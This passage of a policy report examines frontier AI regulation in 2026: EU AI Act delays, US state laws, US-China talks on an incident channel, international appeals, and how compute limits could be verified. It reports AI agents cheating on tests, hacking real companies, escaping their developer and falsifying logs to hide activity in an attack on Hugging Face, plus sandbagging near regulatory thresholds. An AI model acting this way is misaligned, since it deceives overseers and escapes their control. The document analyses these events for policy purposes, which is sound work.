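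The biggest delay is to the rules for high-risk uses. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The rules for hiring and credit scoring, which were the core of the 2021 draft, will take effect more than two years after the rules for frontier models, which weren't in that draft. People who feared that talk of catastrophe would push present harms aside can cite this as an example, though the Commission said it delayed the rules because technical standards weren't ready.

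The Omnibus did speed up one rule about a present harm, a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban starts on December 2, 2026. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X over such images from its Grok tool, but it used the Digital Services Act because it could not yet use its powers under the AI Act.

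Von der Leyen apparently saw no conflict between the delay and short timelines. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU's budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Six months later, her Commission proposed the Omnibus. The delay is compatible with her forecast because it left the frontier rules alone, but one might also have expected a leader who anticipated human-level reasoning within a year to hire more people to supervise it.

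California will provide the first official figures on enforcement in the United States. From January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will give the public a rough idea of how often incidents occur, but it will not name the companies, and the individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

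### The sponsors ask for something stronger

On September 3, 2026, the legislators who had led the three state laws said publicly that the laws would not be enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once, with independent third parties able to verify compliance. The legislators wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe and that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act. They still wanted state, federal and international rules.

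The five signatories, including Scott Wiener of California, based their statement on incidents in which agents schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The statement came out five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and nine days before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, so neither warning can have prompted it. It resembles the July letter in which AI company employees asked Washington to help build the tools to do the same thing.

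The state laws don't limit how fast a developer may work, as long as it publishes its plans, follows them and reports its accidents. The statement doesn't bind developers. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking federal antitrust law, and state legislators can't exempt them from it.

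## What have countries agreed with one another?

No government has signed a treaty that limits how capable AI may become. Dozens of countries have endorsed statements of principle, and the United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but stronger agreements have only been proposed.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, produced the only binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. Governments that join promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to consider whether some uses need a ban. The treaty exempts national security and sets no limits on training AI models.

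| What | When | Status | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Signed treaty | The US, Britain, the EU and others |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | In both governments' statements | The US and China |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed, voluntary | More than 80 countries |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | September 2026 | Signed appeal, not binding | 22 leaders |
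| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Announced by both governments | The US and China |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November 2026 | Announced by the US | The US and China |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for November 2027 | Proposed by Britain | The G20 |
| An international body to oversee AI | No date | Proposed by Finland, Norway and others | UN members |

### Washington and Beijing

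The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* described as a mismatch. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that China's official summary echoed the White House statement. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the nuclear understanding as the only concrete one the two countries had reached on AI.

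Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in Manhattan, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons.

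Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced two results, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost word for word the same, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

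The leaders differed more over the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

An incident channel makes sense even between rivals. If a Chinese company's agents escaped and broke into an American hospital, Washington might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. But the channel is useful only if each government knows what has happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each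 other. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States has only state laws on AI incidents, and those may not have covered even the Hugging Face attack, in which nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, the type of incident a foreign government would want to hear about quickly.

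### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

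Those are two different rules. A drone that independently picks out and destroys a single truck would break the first but perhaps not the second.

China's account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. Yet on the same day, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war. Since Trump and Xi could put a principle in writing when they wanted to, it is safer to treat Bessent's version as one government's description of a conversation until China confirms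 it.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, adds that the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China had threatened to retaliate.

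Both warnings and incidents contributed to the talks. The presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos and two months before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That attack and the resignations and essays of September came too late to have started the process, but they probably help explain why uncontrollable agents were on Bessent's list.

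### How China sees loss of control

Xi's line about human control had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government published in October 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The most explicit official description of the danger is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024. One future risk it lists is AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. Western researchers warn of similar dangers, apart from self-awareness. A second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. But the framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore.

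China's binding rules deal mostly with what AI tells the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from 2024 calls for developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, starting with content that incites people to subvert the state. Chinese officials can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, a power Congress has not given American officials. But the measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a system that automates AI research inside a laboratory. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitoring AI risks.

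The Chinese texts are good evidence that officials understand the argument, but weak evidence of what they would sacrifice because of it. Sceptics can fairly argue that Beijing gives up nothing by endorsing "human control", and that any slowdown would help the country that is behind. But the Chinese government tests chatbots for subversive answers, and it has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control.

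### New Delhi and the scientists

At the G20 summit in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India called for a global compact on AI with human oversight and "safety-by-design", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. The AI Impact Summit he hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the successor to the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, produced a milder, voluntary declaration that was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

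The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio's international group of experts finished in time for the summit, gives no date for human-level AI. The experts thought that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically, for example if AI began to accelerate AI research. They found that existing systems show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control for good, but not at a level that would let them do so. They reported that researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

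That was a reasonable summary in February. Nine months later Britain's AI Security Institute, which had seen data from OpenAI and Anthropic, was more worried. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, published on November 30, it said that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute still said it was highly uncertain. It also said that shortages of computing power and data could slow progress, and acknowledged that many of its figures came from the companies themselves (Inc. Russia, 2026).

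### The UN in September

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments meet to compare approaches. Neither can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI.

On September 21 the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance,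 and call governments together once AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The appeal has signatories from 20 countries. Some reports say 22, which is the number of signatories, but two are from Finland and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. No one signed for the United States, China, Britain or France. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that he and his Finnish colleague were responding to concerns from AI company representatives, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). This is one of the clearer cases of the warnings leading to a government initiative, though the appeal also cites AI systems that broke into real computers.

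InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the appeal's organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. The appeal names no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate nearly all the important terms.

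The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, as quoted in LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". On September 23, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute that countries should stop waiting for one another, license AI companies at once and halt recursive self-improvement.

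### Burnham's compact

Burnham did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. He told the General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" and work for a single set of global principles when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

He became much more urgent on November 30. Speaking to a committee of MPs, he said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The plan, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

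- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public benefits from AI, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first three have much in common with the appeal he didn't sign. The leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

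The institute's letter was the immediate reason for the speech, but the week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

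Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill. A week after the Bletchley summit of 2023, the science secretary at the time, Michelle Donelan, also said the government preferred global agreement, because a law would take about a year and "we don't have a year to wait", according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Three years later, Britain still has no such law, and there is no binding global agreement.

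The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes reports that ministers delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. The AI Security Institute can test American models only with the companies' permission, which ministers risked losing. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said this dependence was partly why Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington. But companies can also withdraw voluntary access, and Britain would need a law to enforce the compact anyway. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would have some effect. Burnham would lose some goodwill in Washington by drafting one now, but would save time if the G20 did agree.

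### How could one country check another?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run of more than 10^27 operations, or let AI agents use more than a tenth of a company's research computing power. To trust the deal, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, what they are being used for, and who or what is directing the research.

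A chip like NVIDIA's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^27 operations would take 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need about 290,000 of these chips. Newer chips would cut the number by half or more, but it would still be hard to buy that many unnoticed, because only a few companies can make them. American officials know roughly how many chips they have licensed for sale to China, but less about chips that are smuggled, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips that China makes itself.

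The next step is to find the data centres. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 290,000 would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as 340,000 American homes. Satellites can already spot the buildings, power lines and cooling plant for a site of that size. A developer could spread the work over several smaller sites, though it would take longer. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

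Inspectors need some access to the site to find out what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The owner would later hand over records of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun small parts of them to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They would need to check only a few chips. If a secret run used 290,000 out of a million declared chips, a random sample of 20 would have about a 0.1% chance (0.71^20) of missing all of them.

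No two governments have such a system today, and it wouldn't find chips the owner had hidden. The records would also contain trade secrets, so both countries would have to trust the place where inspectors did the rerunning. Reinforcement learning would be hard to tell apart from serving customers, because a model in that stage of training spends much of its time producing answers.

Automated research is the hardest part to check from outside. Counting chips reveals almost nothing about whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February, according to the AI Security Institute's letter. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to share it. The institute also warned that companies use their best models internally for months before release, and that outsiders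 often can't check whether companies follow their own safety rules. A limit on automated research would require inspectors with access to a company's internal logs, much like the embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed. Neither the United States nor China has offered the other such access.

### What checking would do to the race

American officials say they can't slow down because China wouldn't. This reasoning is sound if neither country can check whether the other has slowed down. Suppose each government ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as racing ahead while the other waits, both slowing down, both racing, and waiting while the other races ahead. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would both prefer that both slow down.

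Reliable checks rule out each government's best and worst outcomes, in which only one of them slows, because a government that sees its rival cheating can start racing again. That leaves both slowing or both racing, and both governments prefer to slow. The checks don't have to be perfect. If a secret run takes four months and inspectors have a 70% chance of catching it in any one month, independently of the others, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. If they catch it after two months, the cheating government has gained at most about two months.

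All this depends on both governments preferring a joint slowdown to a race. A president who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and that his country is well ahead, may prefer to race even with inspectors in every data centre. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to think it can catch up. If both sides expect to win, better inspections won't persuade them to slow down. But officials who say they are racing because they fear China would cheat should at least want to fund research into detecting cheating.

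### Is a treaty realistic?

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow. Some Chinese experts agree. A scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that negotiating a world agreement takes years while companies carry on, and says governments could act sooner by enforcing existing laws against hacking.

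Another objection is technical. Because training methods keep improving, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs, and a lower limit could be broken with fewer hidden chips. A treaty would also do little about models that are already free to download.

These are strong reasons to doubt that 190 countries will agree on a treaty by 2027, but weaker reasons to doubt a deal between the United States and China. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models, so the two governments could restrain most frontier development without waiting for the UN. They could start with notice of very large training runs, shared incident reports and visits to a few declared data centres, rather than a limit on training. Each of these measures would be useful by itself, and inspectors would learn how to do the harder checks. Spielkamp's proposal is compatible with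 this, since governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate. The improvement in training methods is a harder problem, and a reason to start early, while dangerous training runs are still too big to hide.

Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" at the UN, but eight weeks later he was talking about working on regulations with Xi. A deal between the two presidents therefore looks more likely than a new international agency.

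## Should law rest on a forecast that experts dispute?

It can be sensible to act on a forecast that will probably turn out wrong. A town that thinks a flood is unlikely next year may still build a flood wall, because flood damage would cost far more than the wall.

AI laws need an early start because they take so long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not punish the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Scholars call the general difficulty the "pacing problem", according to *Radical Optionality*, because technology often changes faster than the law can adapt. (This has a different meaning from the "pacing" that AI company employees asked for, which is a deliberate slowdown.)

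The harm may also be permanent. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but it may be unable to restore human control of AI once people have lost it.

### The arithmetic of acting early

An early rule is worth having if

p × r × D > C

where:

- p is the chance that a dangerous system arrives before rules could otherwise be ready
- r is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent
- D is the harm to expect if the system arrives and there is no rule
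- C is the cost of the rule, including any useful work it stops.

Dividing both sides by r × D gives the lowest p that justifies the rule: p > C ÷ (r × D).

Here is an example with invented numbers. A rule requiring outside audits and incident reports costs $2 billion over five years. A swarm of AI agents would do $500 billion of damage, and the rule would prevent 1% of that, or $5 billion. The threshold for p is then 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The table keeps the cost at $2 billion and changes the other two numbers.

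| Share of harm prevented (r) | D = $50 billion | D = $500 billion | D = $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Never | Never | 20% |
| 1% | Never | 40% | 4% |
| 5% | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |

"Never" means that the rule would cost more than it saved even if the system were certain to arrive.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the system will arrive within the five years, and another gives 5%. Both should support the rule in two of the nine cases and oppose it in three, so their disagreement matters only in the other four. Legislators could therefore sometimes ignore the dispute over timelines, but only if they knew r and D, and they don't. The oldest American law on frontier models is less than a year old, too new to show what it prevents, and D is the cost of something that has never happened.

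The formula works badly when D includes extinction. D is the expected harm, so it depends on a guess about how likely extinction is once the system exists. If eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each and extinction is certain, D is $8,000 trillion. A pause that cost $1 trillion and prevented a tenth of that harm would then be worthwhile if p were above about 0.13%. If the chance of extinction is 1%, D is $80 trillion and the threshold rises a hundredfold, to 12.5%.

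With a large enough D, almost any precaution passes the test. Sarma and colleagues raise the same objection in their examination of this argument for RAND. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describing such estimates as speculation presented as numbers. They point out that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't worry much about alien invasions.

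They are right that nobody should pass a law because a formula gave 0.13%. But a government that waits is also relying on a guess about p, though an unwritten one. The formula is more useful for identifying which guess a policy depends on than for choosing the policy.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 types of harm, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each type of harm they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse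 of democracy around the world.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions, meaning cost-effective ones, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: those two, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

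These numbers are alarming, but an event can count as a catastrophe while falling far short of extinction. The botnet that Dario Amodei fears, which would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, would count even if it killed no one. Forecasters in tournaments that used a far stricter standard, such as 800 million deaths, put the probability at 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

The experts work on AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do.

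The ratings also don't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the overall chance would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since one AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If every expert had the same disaster in mind for every category, the overall chance would be closer to 22%.

The survey does not also give a reliable value for r, the share of catastrophes that precautions would prevent, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. In the experts' estimates, precautions cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by nearly half, from 21.5% to 12%. But the survey deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined a reporting law while another imagined licensing.

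The study is decent evidence that many specialists think AI could do enormous damage by 2030, and that most of the ways it could do so don't require human-level AI. It is therefore better support for rules that protect against many kinds of harm than for a ban aimed at one. The specialists answered before Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so they might be more worried about cyberattacks now.

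### What early rules can cost

A rule written too early may cover the wrong things. California's legislators wrote SB 53 partly to deal with loss of control, yet its definition of an incident may not cover the best-known case of AI agents escaping their developer. Legislators can fix a definition, but only if they return to the subject. If the $2 billion rule in the example turned out to be useless and stayed in force for 25 years, it would cost $10 billion.

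Compliance also costs a small developer a larger share of its income than it costs a big one, and critics cite this when they accuse the leading companies of seeking rules to shut out rivals. Sarma and colleagues add that obstacles to open models could leave a few companies with most of the power. They also warn that restrictions can hinder defenders. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a stricter filter against hacking, for example, the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests.

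These losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, whereas people would notice a disaster and blame whoever failed to prepare for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly about the power of the state. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare controls on AI with controls on nuclear weapons. The nuclear controls were expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that openly available models are at most months behind the best closed ones. A government that restricted only closed models would therefore delay access to their capabilities by only a few months. For a longer delay, it would have to restrict open models too, then access to capable models over the internet, and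 perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The Fable shutdown, which came after the essay, had all three features. The government acted on a jailbreak rather than an attack, every user lost access, and Congress had no part in the decision.

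In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This supports the warning about early rules, but it also shows that governments can reverse such rules.

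Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some interventions. They accept that limiting access to a new model may help briefly, and that testing before release could give defenders a head start. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. They also describe transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who think AI is a much stranger technology than they do.

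### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's alternative

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan set up a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, summarise its outlook in four claims:

- Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than the speed at which AI improves.
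- Existing institutions keep society stable, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI risks, and getting AI to do what its developers intend is only one. The most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

They disagree with two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to change. They place many AI company leaders in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the main way to keep people safe is to slow the improvement of AI. The second group treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them.

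In medicine, for example, someone in the first group might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and someone in the second that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second person is right about the obstacle but should go on to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

Resilience means putting defences where an attack would occur. Schools, hospitals and power companies would get help finding flaws in their software, and firms that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous sequences. Both measures work against human attackers as well as AI ones, regardless of where the AI model was developed.

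The three researchers expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test it. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks.

Their evidence so far comes from two cases. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, left more than half of one budget unspent, and ignored the paper's length limit.

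Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also that some of their own group are known for doubting explosive progress. A few of the failures, such as not spending the budget, look easy to fix, but poor judgement about which idea to pursue may be much harder.

Kirgis and colleagues expect "dramatic returns" if developers can easily remove the remaining obstacles to automated research. If developers can't, they expect the slowest parts of the work to limit the overall pace, a principle known as Amdahl's law. For example, if AI speeds up only 55% of the work, making that part 12 times as fast roughly doubles the overall pace, and making it 100 times as fast raises the overall pace to only 2.2 times the original. This limit no longer applies if AI learns to do the other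 45%.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed doesn't settle the matter, because its index also covers tasks that are easy to check.

The weakest part of the STABL position is its timing. Slow adoption may protect workers, but, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, it doesn't protect a hospital from hackers, who can use a new model on the day they get it. Resilience depends on new funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is not known for being good at either. If AI research becomes automated in 2027, most hospitals will not be ready. The STABL programme therefore depends on a forecast too, though less than a pause does, since secure software helps a hospital whether or not the forecast is right.

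### Which policies depend on a date?

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The table applies this distinction to the main proposals, using 2028 as an example of an early arrival and 2060 as an example of a late one.

| Policy | If human-level AI arrives in 2028 | If it arrives in 2060 | Depends on the date? |
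|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Officials hear about escaped agents sooner | Officials still learn about hacking and accidents | Little |
| Outside testing | Testers may find a dangerous ability in time | Testers still find weaknesses in ordinary products | Little |
| Security against theft | Spies and criminals find it harder to steal a dangerous model | Companies still protect valuable software | Little |
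| Wait before internal use | Staff can test a model before it helps build the next | Each model takes longer, for less benefit | Somewhat |
| Two-year pause from 2027 | The pause covers the most dangerous period | The pause ends 31 years too early | Heavily |
| Ban on superintelligence | The ban may prevent the worst outcome | The ban may block useful research for decades | Heavily |

Even a mistimed pause would give legislators time to write laws and researchers time to study safety. But its drawbacks are certain, while its main benefit depends on when human-level AI arrives. Even a ban that ends when certain conditions are met, rather than on a set date, needs a reason to start now.

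Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looked for measures that would be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research. They also wanted to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Their recommendations include incident reports, whistleblower protection, better security, and research on how rival countries could check each other's computing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on that last subject.

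They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, or $420 million over five years. If there were a 10% chance of a $500 billion disaster, that money would pay for itself by preventing 0.84% of the damage. A sceptic about short timelines could accept that bet. A $1 trillion pause could not pay for itself even if the same disaster were certain and the pause prevented all of it, so the case for a pause has to rest on a much worse disaster.

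Even policies that would help under most forecasts take time to set up. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready, so they recommend starting now with the quickest ones. A law requiring companies to report incidents could work within months, but a testing body would first have to hire people whom AI companies also want.

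### Triggers instead of dates

Legislators can also avoid choosing a date by writing a law that takes effect when AI reaches a certain ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the trigger to the problem. Security rules should depend on what a model can do, and help for workers can depend on job losses, though officials need to set up the retraining and insurance schemes years earlier. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts.

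They say officials should reconsider a long timeline if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research.

Both triggers are harder to define than they sound. Whether AI does half of AI research, the second trigger, depends on how research is measured. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, so if research means code, the company has passed the trigger. OpenAI's research organisation would also pass if the measure were effort, because its agents do 5.7 workdays for every human one, or about 85% of the total. But in August Claude did most of the work in only 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, and by that measure Anthropic would not pass. A law that just said "half of AI research" would leave the company and the regulator to argue about which figure counts.

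The software trigger must specify a success rate. For one model from late 2025, the tasks it could complete half the time were more than ten times as long as those it could complete 80% of the time. Requiring 80% rather than 50% could easily delay the trigger by more than a year.

Companies may also try to influence the result. Meta once entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, where it did better than the version people could download. If crossing a threshold triggered costly rules, a company would instead have a motive to make its model look weak or to stop just short of the threshold. Independent testers with private questions would help, as long as they could test models that the company uses only internally.

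Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to work automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed astonishing, and that no single one changed policy much. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But the same history is also a good argument for committing in advance, because officials who could decide later mostly did nothing.

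Fist and colleagues propose a middle course in which the government would set thresholds for the danger from automated AI research. Crossing one would prompt officials to consider moving researchers and computing power to safety work, defence or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they think the option won't exist unless someone prepares it. A deadline would strengthen their plan. If officials had 30 days to act or explain publicly why not, they would find it hard to ignore a real warning, and little harm would come from a false alarm.

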